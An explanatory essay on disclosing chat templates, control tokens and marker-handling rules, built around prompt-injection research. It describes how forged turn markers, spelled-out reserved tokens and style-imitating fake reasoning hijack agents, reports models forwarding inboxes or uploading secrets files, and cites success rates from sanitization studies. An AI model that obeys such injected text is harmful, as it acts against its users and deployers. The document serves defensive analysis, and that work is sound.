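# Should AI developers disclose input formatting, control tokens and template handling?

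## How a conversation becomes tokens, and what could be disclosed about it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. It works on tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and it computes which token is likely to come next. In a chat assistant, software joins all the messages so far into a single stream of tokens before the model answers, with markers to show who wrote what. A model's input formatting consists of the markers, the rules for joining the messages, and the treatment of ordinary text that looks like a marker.

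Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, normally publish the format with the model. Vendors of closed APIs, which sell access to a hosted model and keep its weights private, mostly do not. The difference matters most to deployers, the businesses that build products on someone else's model. Their products pass the model emails, web pages and customer reviews from strangers, who can write text that imitates the markers. Whether developers should disclose their formatting depends on how much the information would help deployers and how much it would help attackers.

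### From messages to token ids

A program that uses a chat model sends it a list of messages, each with a role (who is speaking) and content (the words). *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, whose software library many open-weight models run on, lists the common roles as user, assistant (the model itself) and system (standing instructions for how the model should behave). Agents, which are models that can operate other software, also need a tool role for results from sources such as a search engine, a mailbox or a database.

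Two pieces of software then turn the list into numbers. The chat template is a set of rules that writes the messages out in order and puts markers around them. The tokenizer cuts the text into pieces and looks up each piece's number, its token id, in a fixed vocabulary. Most ids stand for ordinary text, but a few stand for control tokens, also called special or reserved tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines these as vocabulary entries that carry structural meaning instead of linguistic content, such as the start of a sequence or of a user's turn.

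Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ChatBug*, write the result for a conversation with one message as

x = b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂

where ⊕ means "followed by", b is the control token that begins a turn, e is the one that ends it, r₁ is the role "user", r₂ is the role "assistant", and m is the message. The odd-looking part is the end, where an assistant turn opens and nothing fills it. This is deliberate. The model can only continue a stream, and Hugging Face warns that without those last tokens it may carry on writing the user's message instead of replying to it. Everything in the formula apart from m comes from the template. In a product that reads email or web pages, m can come from anyone.

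There is no standard template. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model, but Mistral-7B-Instruct puts a bracketed tag before and after each user message, while Zephyr-7B labels the speaker at the start of every turn. According to Hugging Face, either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong control tokens. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), a study that kept a text fixed and changed only the role assigned to it, lists each model's opening and closing tags because the tokens that mark a "tool" or "system" role differ considerably between model families. Deployers therefore can't infer much about one model's format from another's.

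### One stream, many authors

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes an email assistant that can read, send and forward messages. The user asks it to read the latest email, which proposes a meeting at ten and then gives an instruction to forward the whole inbox to the sender. The model follows it. A human secretary could easily tell a letter from a request made by their boss in person, but the model receives both as numbers in the same sequence. It can distinguish them only by the markers and by how each passage reads.

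In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in content that a model reads so that the model acts against the wishes of its user or deployer. In direct injection, the end user types the instructions, for example to make a translation service do something other than translate. In indirect injection, the instructions arrive in third-party material, such as a web page or a tool's output. Indirect injection is more troubling for most deployers because the victim is often a user who only asked for a summary.

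The name comes from the programmer Simon Willison. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed it by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. SQL is the language in which programs query a database, and a careless program builds its query by pasting a visitor's username into the middle of a command. A visitor can then pick a "username" that closes the quotation early and continues with a command to delete the table. The cure is a parameterized query: the program sends the command and the username separately, and the database never treats the username as a command. Developers who built on GPT-3, OpenAI's model of the time, also assembled prompts by pasting strings together, and Willison wished for an interface that took instructions and data as separate inputs. (By April 2023 he had come to think this extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, with current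 models.)

### The same string as one token or as six

If the control token that opens a turn has its own id, and only the template can produce that id, then nobody can forge a turn by typing. But in August 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy warned, in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, that many tokenizers scan incoming text for strings that spell a control token and convert them into the actual token.

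Willison (2024), in a note with the same title, worked the point through on Phi-3-mini, a small open-weight model from Microsoft. Phi-3 opens the assistant's turn with a marker that consists of the word "assistant" inside vertical bars and angle brackets. When he passed that string to the tokenizer with its default settings, it returned a single id, 32001, the reserved one. Then he switched on an option, available in Hugging Face's library since August 2023, that splits special tokens. The same string came back as six ids: 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989 and 29958. All six are ordinary vocabulary entries, which the tokenizer would use for brackets, bars and bits of words anywhere else. (29989 turns up twice because there are two vertical bars.)

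Suppose that a web page contains this string and an agent fetches the page. With the default settings, the tool's output includes the number 32001, which the template also inserts to open a genuine assistant turn. In the formula above, m now contains a turn marker. With splitting on, the model instead receives six numbers that only spell out the marker. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that the spelling alone quite often fools models. Someone reading the logs couldn't tell which encoding the model received. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) notes that both encodings decode to identical text, so the request, the served text and the audit log show the same string either way.

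Karpathy's example was the tokenizer of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model. By default, it put a start-of-text token (id 128000) before his string and turned an end-of-text marker inside the string into the reserved id 128001. He argued for a remedy like the parameterized query: software should never create control tokens by searching a string for them. Separate code should insert them, and everything else should be encoded with the ordinary vocabulary.

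This is easy to get wrong if a program fills in the template before tokenizing, because the tokenizer then receives one long string in which genuine and forged markers look identical. Switching on the splitting option at that stage would break up both. Willison hoped that Hugging Face's function for applying chat templates handled this correctly, and said he would like to see confirmation. Correct handling still could not be assumed two years later, when Zhan and colleagues reported that vLLM, a common program for serving open-weight models, passes marker text inside a tool result to the model as the reserved id. Edelman and colleagues say special tokens can never appear inside message content, which is a fair account of the design but is true of a particular service only if its software and settings enforce it.

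The splitting option can miss tool-protocol markers, which frame a model's tool calls and their results. The option only splits markers that the tokenizer configuration declares special, and Zhan and colleagues found that many configurations do not declare these.

So each service has a rule for handling marker-like text in a message, whether or not anybody chose it. The service can encode the text as ordinary text, remove it, reject the request, or turn the text into a control token. The first three are forms of sanitization, which stops such text from acting as a real marker. On a closed service, an outsider has to guess which rule applies. When Karpathy asked ChatGPT to repeat an end-of-text marker, it could not, and he could only guess that the service had deleted the string or done something worse. A year earlier, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini had run into the same marker by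 accident. Carlini (2023), in *Little Bobby ‹|endoftext|›*, reports that GPT-4 seemed to ignore the marker when it came from the user. When the model itself produced the marker, it switched from discussing a tokenizer to discussing obesity. He speculates that the code around the model checked for an end-of-conversation token but not for the end-of-document one.

### Ranking the speakers

Markers would achieve little if the model gave every speaker equal weight. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI argued that models did roughly that. They proposed training models to rank text by its source, which they called an instruction hierarchy. For cases where a lower-ranking instruction conflicted with a higher-ranking one, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction.

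The current order, in OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), is system, then developer, then user, then tool. ("Developer" here means the application's developer, i.e. the deployer.) Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give it an exact form. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that the i-th role's instructions allow, counting from the top. Then

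Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection contains anything, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if it is empty.

In OpenAI's example, the deployer sets up a maths tutor that must not give away answers, and a student asks for just the answer to x² + 2x + 1 = 0. No response can satisfy both instructions, so the tutor sets aside the student's request and starts to factor the equation instead.

Read literally, the formula would allow some tool instructions that the 2024 paper ruled out. An order in an email to forward the inbox doesn't contradict a request to read that email, so the intersection isn't empty and the order would survive. Wallace and colleagues avoided this by assuming that the model should ignore any instruction that appeared during browsing or tool use. Their training examples of such injections came only from browsing, because they wanted to test whether the model would also learn to ignore injections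 from other tools. OpenAI likewise wants models to ignore malicious instructions in tool output.

The training helps a good deal but doesn't guarantee robustness. Guo and colleagues used it to raise GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its robustness against human attackers who adapted to the model from 63.8% to 88.2%.

OpenAI also publishes the ranking as policy. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, contains a "chain of command" that gives every instruction an authority level, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the October 2026 revision includes an updated version. The chain of command covers how a model should treat text that already has a role, but the template and the tokenizer assign that role. Because providers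 train models to give more weight to privileged labels, mislabelled text can gain authority it shouldn't have, and *When Context Gets Root* (2026) treats correct labelling as a security requirement in its own right. Edelman and colleagues distinguish attacks that try to get a model to forget the hierarchy from attacks that exploit it by passing off a stranger's text as the user's, which can work even on a model that obeys its user perfectly.

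### Who controls each step

Suppose the deployer of the email assistant runs an open-weight model on its own machines. The deployer then controls every step between the list of messages and the token ids. It can read and change the template, choose how the tokenizer treats marker text, and print the ids to check the result. Following Karpathy's advice to visualize your tokens and test your code requires this kind of control. Deployers who have it can still make mistakes. Karpathy expected about half of the code in circulation to have bugs of this sort, and he partly blamed poor documentation.

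Suppose instead that the deployer rents the same model from a host, a company that serves open-weight models through its own API. The template is still public, but the host's server applies it and runs the tokenizer. Zhan and colleagues write that the defender decides which ids the model receives, which is true of a company that runs its own server. With a rented model, the deployer's product reads strangers' email, but the host picks the tokenizer settings. The deployer can run the published tokenizer itself to find out what the defaults do, but not whether the host kept them. If the API accepts only strings, the deployer also has no way to request one encoding or the other.

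On a closed API, the vendor controls the template, the tokenizer settings and any text it adds itself. The deployer chooses what text to send and under which role, and can filter that text beforehand if it knows what to filter for.

Wallace and colleagues advise deployers to put their own task instructions in the system message and third-party text in a separate user message, so that the model has a boundary between them. Plenty of software combines them instead. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) examines deployers that use Handlebars, a text-templating tool, to write out a conversation with several roles as one string, which they then send as a single user message. The deployer's instructions and the third-party text therefore have the same role before the vendor's template is applied. No disclosure by the vendor would fix this, although a clear account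 of how the API treats roles might discourage the practice.

### What a developer could disclose

"Disclose the formatting" can mean any of five things, and a developer could do some without the others.

- The template: the rules that turn a list of messages into the stream, including where tool results go and which tokens open the model's reply.
- The list of control tokens. To be of use against injection it would have to cover tool-protocol markers too, whether or not the tokenizer's configuration calls them special. A list gives the spelling of the markers but not the arrangement.
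- The handling rule: what the service does when message content contains marker-like text.
- Any text the vendor adds to the input. This can be as small as Llama 3's start-of-text token or as large as a whole system message. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues wrote that only the application developer could supply the system message; in the account that Guo and colleagues give in 2026, the model provider writes it, with safety guidelines and tool definitions, and the deployer has the developer role one rank below. On such an API the highest-ranking text in the stream is text that the deployer did not write.
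- Changes to any of these. The developer role is itself one, since OpenAI added it after the hierarchy was first in use. Without notices of this kind outsiders have to experiment. Willison reports that William Liu ran 31 test texts through seven GPT models, from GPT-5.5 to the GPT-6 series, got 44,794 tokens from every one of them, and inferred that the tokenizer had probably stayed the same. Matching counts are decent evidence about the tokenizer. They leave open whether the handling rule changed.

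A vendor can state the handling rule, unlike the other items, without revealing the template or any control token. "We encode any text in message content that matches a control token as ordinary text" fully answers the question that Karpathy could not settle from outside. The statement should also name the channels it covers, since a service could treat typed messages and tool results differently, and it should mention tool-protocol markers. Otherwise it could be true of every token the configuration declares special and still leave tool results, which can carry strangers' text, unprotected.

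A developer could disclose all five items without publishing the model's weights. The format is a convention for feeding input to the model and is separate from the weights it learned, so a vendor could publish the whole template while keeping the model on its own servers. Downloading a model doesn't provide all five items either. The download normally includes the tokenizer and the template, but not the configuration of a particular host's server.

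A product's system prompt contains the directions that a company writes for its own assistant, while the template determines where those directions sit in the token stream. Companies have commercial reasons to keep system prompts private, since they can contain what Wallace and colleagues call "well-curated business logic", but those reasons don't apply to the format. System prompts and formatting overlap most in the text that a vendor adds to a deployer's API requests, but a vendor could describe that text and still keep the prompt of its own consumer app private.

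A vulnerability report usually goes from an outsider to the developer and concerns a single flaw at a particular time. Carlini told OpenAI about the end-of-text behaviour on July 18, 2023, OpenAI replied that it was not worried about anyone exploiting it, and he published in early August. A handling rule describes how the service normally behaves. If OpenAI had published one, Carlini could have checked what he saw against it instead of guessing at the cause.

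## What sanitizing control tokens achieves

If a vendor published its handling rule, the most reassuring rule would be that text inside a message can never become a control token. The protection this gives a deployer depends on how much of an attack's success comes from control tokens. Several groups measured that in 2026, using open-weight models so that they could choose the encoding.

### Where sanitization can happen

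An email passes through three pieces of software before the model reads it, and each could sanitize it. The deployer's application comes first and handles the email as a string of characters. It can delete or alter markers in the text, or refuse to send it, but only if its programmers know about those markers. The vendor's API comes next, and it can reject the request or clean the message without guesswork because the vendor knows its own markers. The tokenizer comes last and is the only stage where marker text can be passed to the model unaltered without acting as a marker.

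Tokenizer libraries differ in how they handle marker text by default. According to a comment in the code of MaxText, open-source software for training language models, OpenAI's tokenizer library tiktoken raises an error by default when it meets marker text. One setting makes it encode the marker as ordinary text, and another makes it produce the control token. These options cover three of the four handling rules, and the fourth, removal, needs separate code. Willison's test on Phi-3 showed that Hugging Face's library produces the control token by default, so a programmer who switches to it from tiktoken without changing the settings goes from rejecting forged markers to converting them into control tokens.

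### Escaping in the deployer's application

Web developers have long had a similar problem with visitors who type HTML into a comment box. The usual remedy is escaping, which rewrites characters that have a special meaning in HTML, such as angle brackets, so that the browser displays them as text. Handlebars escapes values by default, and a developer who wants the raw value writes the variable's name in triple braces instead of double. Handlebars is also the default prompt format in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's toolkit for building LLM applications, so an escaper meant for web pages ends up processing prompts.

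*Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* tested whether Handlebars' escaping protects prompts. The first test, which needed no model, checked which role markers from six formats came out of the escaper unchanged. None did in the three formats that build their markers from angle brackets (ChatML, Llama 3's format and XML-style tags). A third of Llama 2's markers survived because they use square brackets. The labels "Human:" and "Assistant:" and Markdown headings all survived because Handlebars doesn't escape colons or hash signs.

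The second test put the markers into real prompts, in 5,760 trials on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. In each of 16 scenarios, the model received a task and a secret, then an untrusted document with an instruction either to drop the task and print a code word or to reveal the secret. Escaping cut the code-word attack's success rate from 68% to 54% on GPT-4o mini and from 97% to 91% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4.1 mini complied about 95% of the time with or without escaping, and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never complied.

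On GPT-4o mini, escaping reduced the success rate of attacks with Llama 3 markers from 56% to 12% and of attacks with XML-style tags from 94% to 75%. It made no difference to attacks with "Human:" labels (100%) or Markdown headings (88%), as expected from the survival counts. But a bare instruction with no markers succeeded 88% of the time, or 90% after escaping, so an attacker whose Llama 3 markers were escaped would do better to leave them out. The models tested were small and are now old, so the success rates are a poor guide to current products, but the survival counts still hold because they depend only on the escaper.

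The Handlebars study recommends that developers neutralise any text in untrusted input that matches the marker scheme their model uses. This is straightforward with an open-weight model. On a closed API, the deployer doesn't know the scheme, and filtering for every known one would corrupt a lot of harmless text, because the schemes use common characters such as colons, hash signs and square brackets.

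According to the study, the markers it tested reached the APIs as ordinary text, so the trials measured only the effect of the markers' appearance. The researchers expect escaping to matter more on servers that convert surviving markers into control tokens.

### One text, two encodings

Zhan and colleagues isolated the effect of the control tokens themselves by feeding open-weight models raw token ids, which let them encode the same characters in different ways. Their cases came from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an agent working on a user's request receives a tool response containing an attacker's instruction. In "direct harm" cases the attacker wants the agent to call a harmful tool, and in "data stealing" cases the attacker wants it to send away the user's data. The attack succeeds if the agent calls the tool the attacker named. The forged markers always end the tool result and open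 a system turn for the attacker's instruction.

In the Reserved condition, the forged markers reach the model as control tokens, as they would under default settings. In the Split condition, they reach it as ordinary vocabulary. Comparing these two directly would leave a loophole, because splitting the markers also makes the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, and an unusual token sequence can change a model's behaviour by itself. So Zhan and colleagues added a Matched condition. It keeps the control tokens but breaks up ordinary words elsewhere in the tool response until the prompt is exactly as long as in Split. The identity gap is then the difference in attack success rate (ASR):

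Δ = ASR(Matched) − ASR(Split)

On Llama-3.1-8B, direct-harm attacks hijacked the agent in 97.8% of 400 cases under Matched and 39.7% under Split, a gap of 58 points. The extra tokens barely affected the success rate, which was 98.2% under Reserved. The direct-harm results for all four model families were as follows (rounded rates in %, gap in points).

| Model | Control tokens kept (Matched) | Encoded as ordinary text (Split) | Identity gap | Role labels in plain words |
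|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8 | 39.7 | 58.2 | 51.6 |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1 | 11.1 | 60.0 | 0.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8 | 26.2 | 58.6 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 75.3 | 8.1 | 20.4 |

The last column shows the same injection with labels such as "System:" instead of template markers. On Llama-3.1-8B and Seed-OSS-36B, the labels worked better than the split markers, so imitating the template gave the attacker no advantage once the control tokens were gone.

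Qwen3-8B is the exception. Splitting the markers reduced attack success by only 8.1 points on direct harm, and the gap on data stealing was 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The attack still worked mostly because of the markers' spelling, since capitalising the first letter of each split marker cut success by 39 points. The model seems to recognise a new turn from the spelling, and it needs its reasoning to do so. When Zhan and colleagues switched off the reasoning that Qwen3-8B writes before it acts, success under Split fell to 35.8% and the gap widened to almost 50 points.

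A model looks up each token id in a table to get a vector, the list of numbers it computes with. A turn marker's reserved id carries so much weight because its vector takes on its meaning in post-training, where the marker appears only at real boundaries between turns. To test this account, the researchers compared three models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They measured how strongly each model favoured the attacker's tool over the user's. Using control tokens as the markers increased this preference in all three models after tuning, but in none of them before.

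They also kept every token of the Llama-3.1-8B attack in place and changed only the vectors at the marker positions. The attack succeeded 96.1% of the time with the vector of a different control token, 58.4% of the time with the average of the vectors for the spelled-out pieces, and as often as the original attack with the vector of the nearest ordinary token. The last result helps explain why an attacker who searched for spellings that contain no reserved id regained most of the success lost to sanitizing, coming within 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points of the undefended rate for direct harm.

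The 58-point gap comes from InjecAgent, which tests only the model's next tool call, so it is not an estimate for a deployed agent. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that runs whole tasks over several turns and checks whether the attacker's goal was reached, the gap was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for the larger Qwen3-32B. Llama-3.1-8B ran only the banking tasks, where splitting cut the attack success rate from 19.1% to 6.7%. Attacks succeed less often on AgentDojo even without sanitization, so sanitization has less to remove.

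Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already made a similar comparison on Qwen3-8B in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*. When they split the markers into single characters, the probability that the model would call the attacker's tool fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. They concluded that the attack relied on tag-like syntax and not on special tokens.

Zhan and colleagues blame the measurement. They repeated it on their own cases and also got a drop of about a tenth of a point on Qwen3-8B, yet the same character-by-character split reduced completed attacks by 54 points. In their reproduction, the probability concerns only which tool name comes next once the model has begun to write a tool call. On Qwen3-8B it was above 99% in every case they used, so it had almost no room to fall. On Llama-3.1-8B, where it had more room, it dropped from 95.5% to 55.7%. Their explanation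 is convincing, although it rests on a reconstruction with different attack text.

### What the standard option misses

Hugging Face's splitting option puts a model in the Split condition, except for markers not declared special. Zhan and colleagues checked how common those markers are in the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which share 67 tokenizer configurations. They encoded every added token with the option off and on, and counted the tool-protocol markers, including those around a model's reasoning, that stayed whole and that an attacker could place in a message. The option left at least one such marker intact in 33 configurations, which cover 255 of the 400 models. Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models had none. Qwen3, GLM-4.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 had between 5 and 13.

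Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, reached a similar figure with different selection rules. They audited 256 chat tokenizers. By default, all of them turned marker text in a user message into control tokens, and 99.6% also did so through the template-rendering call that serving software uses, which Willison had hoped in 2024 someone would confirm was safe. With the splitting option on, 56.6% of the tokenizers still let at least one marker through. The share was 85% for Qwen's tokenizers and zero for those from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

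The markers that most often get through sanitizing frame tool calls, tool results or reasoning, and they are less dangerous than forged system markers. When Zhan and colleagues forged a second tool result using only these markers, the success rate was 18 to 51 points lower than with a forged system turn. The identity gap was still 9 to 20 points on the four models they tested.

Both groups propose much the same fix, which is to encode untrusted text with a copy of the tokenizer that cannot turn any string into a reserved id but is otherwise unchanged. The version by Zhan and colleagues changed no tokens in 545 ordinary tool outputs from AgentDojo. The shortcut of calling the tokenizer's inner component directly drops leading spaces and returns nothing for emoji, even though it works perfectly on the marker strings that a programmer would be likely to test.

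### Removing, replacing or encoding

Any of these rules keeps out forged control tokens if it covers every marker, but the rules affect the text differently. Yang and colleagues compared four of them on five open-weight models. They put the same injected instruction, an order to print a code string, in user messages for three simple language tasks. The system message only described the task. They also wrote 200 prompts, such as "copy this exactly" or "how many markers are there?", about blocks of text that contained the model's own markers. The averages below are percentages, and those for tool results cover only the two models whose template has a tool role.

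| What happens to marker text | Forged user turn succeeds | Forged system turn succeeds | Forged tool result succeeds | Questions about markers answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes a control token | 99.9 | 46.9 | 33.1 | 8.5 |
| Removed | 74.6 | 64.5 | 34.0 | 2.2 |
| Replaced by a placeholder | 77.8 | 61.8 | 64.4 | 23.0 |
| Respelled in look-alike characters | 94.7 | 59.7 | 23.8 | 24.1 |
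| Encoded as ordinary text | 92.8 | 68.0 | 7.4 | 59.9 |

Encoding did best by far on the questions and left accuracy on the ordinary tasks unchanged. Without sanitization, the models did badly on the questions because copying a marker meant producing the token that ends their own turn. This hardly matters for most products, since few customers write about chat templates, but it could matter a good deal to a company that sells a coding assistant or a log-reading tool.

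Sanitizing had mixed effects on attacks. Removing control tokens worked better than encoding them against forged user turns, but encoding worked much better against forged tool results. Every form of sanitization made forged system turns more successful on average. Yang and colleagues' explanation for encoding is that when the attacker's markers don't work, the text stays inside the live user turn, where the models were more inclined to follow it. So a vendor can block every forged control token and still see one kind of attack succeed more often.

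The results for the forged user turn can also be compared with the identity gap. An instruction succeeded 62.4% of the time on its own, 92.8% behind markers encoded as ordinary text, and 99.9% behind real control tokens. By this measure, a marker's appearance added 30.4 percentage points and its reserved id added only 7.1. For Llama-3.1-8B, the id added 0.3 points, whereas Zhan and colleagues had found 58.

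Much of this conflict looks like another ceiling effect. On Llama-3.1-8B, markers in ordinary encoding already succeeded 99.7% of the time, so control tokens could add at most 0.3 percentage points. Yang and colleagues then added an instruction to the system message to treat the user's message as data and ignore any instructions inside it. The bare injection's success rate on that model fell to 4.1%, while markers in ordinary encoding succeeded 50.0% of the time and real control tokens 98.3%. On Ministral-3-8B, the three rates were 0.0%, 23.3% and 99.0%.

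Many deployers put a sentence like that in their system message. On these two models it worked well against ordinary injections but was useless against forged control tokens, so a deployer who tested it only with plain-language attacks would have been far too confident in it. Results differed on other models. The added instruction stopped nearly everything on Gemma-4-31B, including 92% of forged turns, and stopped nothing on gpt-oss-20b.

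### Injection without control tokens

Even complete sanitization only affects text that resembles a marker. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that models also infer who is speaking from the style of the text, and that they tend to rely on style when it conflicts with the markers.

Their main instrument is a role probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activations which role's tags surround a token. To train it, they wrapped each passage of ordinary web text in the tags for each of five roles in turn: system, user, assistant, tool, and the model's own reasoning. Since the words were the same under every tag, the classifier could only learn the effect of the tags.

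They tried the probe on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, the probe gave an average probability of 85% that the model's reasoning was reasoning. The figure was 83% without any tags and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags. To test whether this held for other conversations, they took 200 real ones and relabelled the users' messages as tool output, which is roughly how an injected command in a web page appears in an agent's input. On four open-weight models, the probe still gave a probability of 76% to 88% that the text was the user's, and never more than 20% that it was tool output.

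They then built an attack on the same principle. They had another model write fake reasoning in the target's style, concluding that the target should comply, and pasted it after a harmful request. The attack does not depend on control tokens. Six OpenAI models had each complied with at most 4% of 313 harmful requests. With the fake reasoning added, the average rose to about 60%. In another test, an agent read a web page with a hidden command to upload a secrets file. The agent uploaded the file in 56% to 70% of attempts when the command came with fake reasoning. Without the fake reasoning, the command succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts on every model but one.

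Success depended much more on how the fake reasoning was phrased than on the quality of its argument. When Ye and colleagues had a model reword the reasoning to make the same argument without the target's verbal habits, success fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd justifications, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%).

In a test of ordinary injections, the attacker's command stayed fixed while the words around it varied across 212 templates. Some templates stated that the following text came from the user. Others used chat headers from other models' formats, which a sanitizer would miss if it looked only for its own model's markers. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probe rated the command least user-like and 70% of the time when the probe rated it most user-like.

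It is disputed whether the model acts on what the probe measures. Owain Mogford, who tests AI systems by attacking them, repeated the work with gpt-oss-20b on a single consumer graphics card and got results in the same direction. He then tried changing the model's internal state directly while leaving the text alone. Shifting it along the probe's reasoning direction had little effect on compliance, but so did shifting it along a direction chosen to change compliance, so the result was not evidence either way. Transplanting whole internal states cut attack success from 75% to 25%, but random changes of the same size did too. One of the paper's authors replied that the templates changed only the declared role, so any hidden cause would have to amount to role identity.

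Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, complicate the picture from another side. They gave models the same command either as a request to carry out or as a note to summarise, with and without quotation marks. A classifier on the models' internal states could tell the two uses apart with a score of about 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when the quotation marks pointed the wrong way. So the distinction between instruction and data was there to be read. But in Qwen-2.5-7B, editing the internal state along that distinction had little effect on the model's choice of tool until late in its computation, where it flipped 82% to 98% of choices. A model can apparently register that a command is data and still fail to use the fact. (These commands were all inside user messages, so the experiment does not test whether models track role markers.)

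Deployers can leave most of this dispute to researchers. Rewording the fake reasoning changed attack success by 51 points without changing any control token, and that result holds whatever mechanism inside the model explains it.

Ye and colleagues overstate their case when they write that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's internal representations. If control tokens did nothing, swapping them for ordinary tokens could not have reduced attackers' success by 58 points on Llama-3.1-8B. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of model. The gardening experiment used gpt-oss-20b, and on that model Yang and colleagues found that real control tokens didn't help the attacker, though a bare instruction already worked 98% of the time. Models probably use both signals, in proportions that vary by model.

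In a later write-up for general readers, Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models now mostly resist the forged-reasoning attack. They think these models have learned to discount reasoning that sounds wrong, including their own, and have not become better at identifying who wrote a piece of text. Other researchers have tried to build a separation between instructions and data into the model. Yang and colleagues tested one such model, which represents the two differently inside the network, and neither plain-language injections nor forged turns succeeded against it. Its accuracy on ordinary tasks was 11 points lower than that of a comparable model without the separation.

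### What a deployer learns from "we sanitize"

Suppose the vendor behind the email assistant announces that it sanitizes control tokens in message content. If the claim is true and covers every marker, a stranger's email can no longer start a genuine turn. The deployer can then remove any filters it built for markers whose spelling it had to guess, and put somewhat more trust in a system message that tells the model to treat emails as data.

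A vendor that says it sanitizes control tokens has not said which handling rule it uses, so customers cannot tell whether the model sees their text as they wrote it. The vendor might also make this claim in good faith because it had switched on the standard splitting option, but the claim would be false for more than half of the open tokenizers that Yang and colleagues audited.

The deployer also doesn't learn how much the risk has fallen. In the experiments by Zhan and colleagues, the benefit of encoding markers as ordinary text ranged from nothing measurable to 65 points, depending on the model and the attacker's goal. They excluded hosted APIs that accept only strings, so finding where a given closed model falls in that range would take separate tests. The announcement has no bearing on an email that asks for the inbox in plain, confident English. Resistance to such an email depends on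 how the vendor trained the model and on what the deployer allows the assistant to do.

Disclosing that an API turns marker text into control tokens would be more useful to a deployer than disclosing that it doesn't. The deployer would learn that anyone who can copy the markers can start a new turn in its product. It would then have to filter every incoming message or change vendors, and it would need the list of markers to filter properly.

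## What open-weight developers and their hosts document

Most open-weight developers publish the tokenizer and the template with the weights, so a deployer can look up the markers in a few minutes. Advice on handling markers that users type is much scarcer. If the deployer rents the model from a host, how they are handled also depends on the host's software, which the developer doesn't control.

### Harmony, the format of OpenAI's open models

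In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, trained on a format called harmony. It described the format in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and published a guide and open-source code for it.

Each harmony message has one of five author roles: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. OpenAI's usual ranking applies, with the assistant's messages just above the tool's. A message can also name a recipient, such as a particular tool. Harmony also labels the message with a channel, which indicates who is meant to see it. The model's reasoning goes in the "analysis" channel, its tool calls in "commentary" and its answers to the user in "final".

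Suppose the email assistant runs on gpt-oss. The deployer describes the mailbox tool in a developer message, and the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The model reasons about the request in the analysis channel, then writes a message to the mailbox tool in the commentary channel. The deployer's program fetches the email and returns it as a tool message, which has the lowest rank. The model then writes its summary in the final channel, and the program shows the user only the summary.

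Control tokens mark the boundaries of all these messages. OpenAI took o200k, the tokenizer it uses for GPT-4o and o4-mini, added tokens for harmony, and released the result in its tiktoken library. Anyone can list the 201,088 entries in its vocabulary. If a host turned marker text in an email into control tokens, the sender could in principle end the tool message early and start a new one that appeared to come from a higher-ranking author or to be the model's own reasoning.

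Other parts of the format have little to do with security. For instance, software should remove the reasoning from earlier turns before it sends a conversation back to the model, and the system message sets the model's reasoning effort. OpenAI calls correct use of the format critical to getting the models' best performance. So it had a strong reason to publish harmony that was unrelated to prompt injection, because the models would have worked badly on everyone else's servers without the format. The same reason applies to any open-weight developer, but it doesn't extend to the handling rule, since a model can perform well on a server that lets strangers forge turns.

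OpenAI's guide to harmony says that people who use gpt-oss through an API or a hosting provider need not worry about the format, because the provider's software handles it. This is sensible advice about writing prompts, but too reassuring for a company whose product reads email from strangers. By default, OpenAI's library rejects marker text, while Hugging Face's converts it into control tokens. A deployer that uses a hosted gpt-oss could therefore get either behaviour, depending on which library the host uses and how the host has configured it.

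### Five developers compared

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* covers Llama 4 and includes what Meta calls the complete list of the model's special tokens, with the purpose of each and examples of conversations and tool calls. The entry for the tokens that enclose a role lists three possible roles (system, user and assistant), but the examples put tool results under a fourth, "ipython". A deployer that built its tests from the list alone would miss the role under which most third-party text reaches an agent. The page has no advice about message text that contains one of the tokens.

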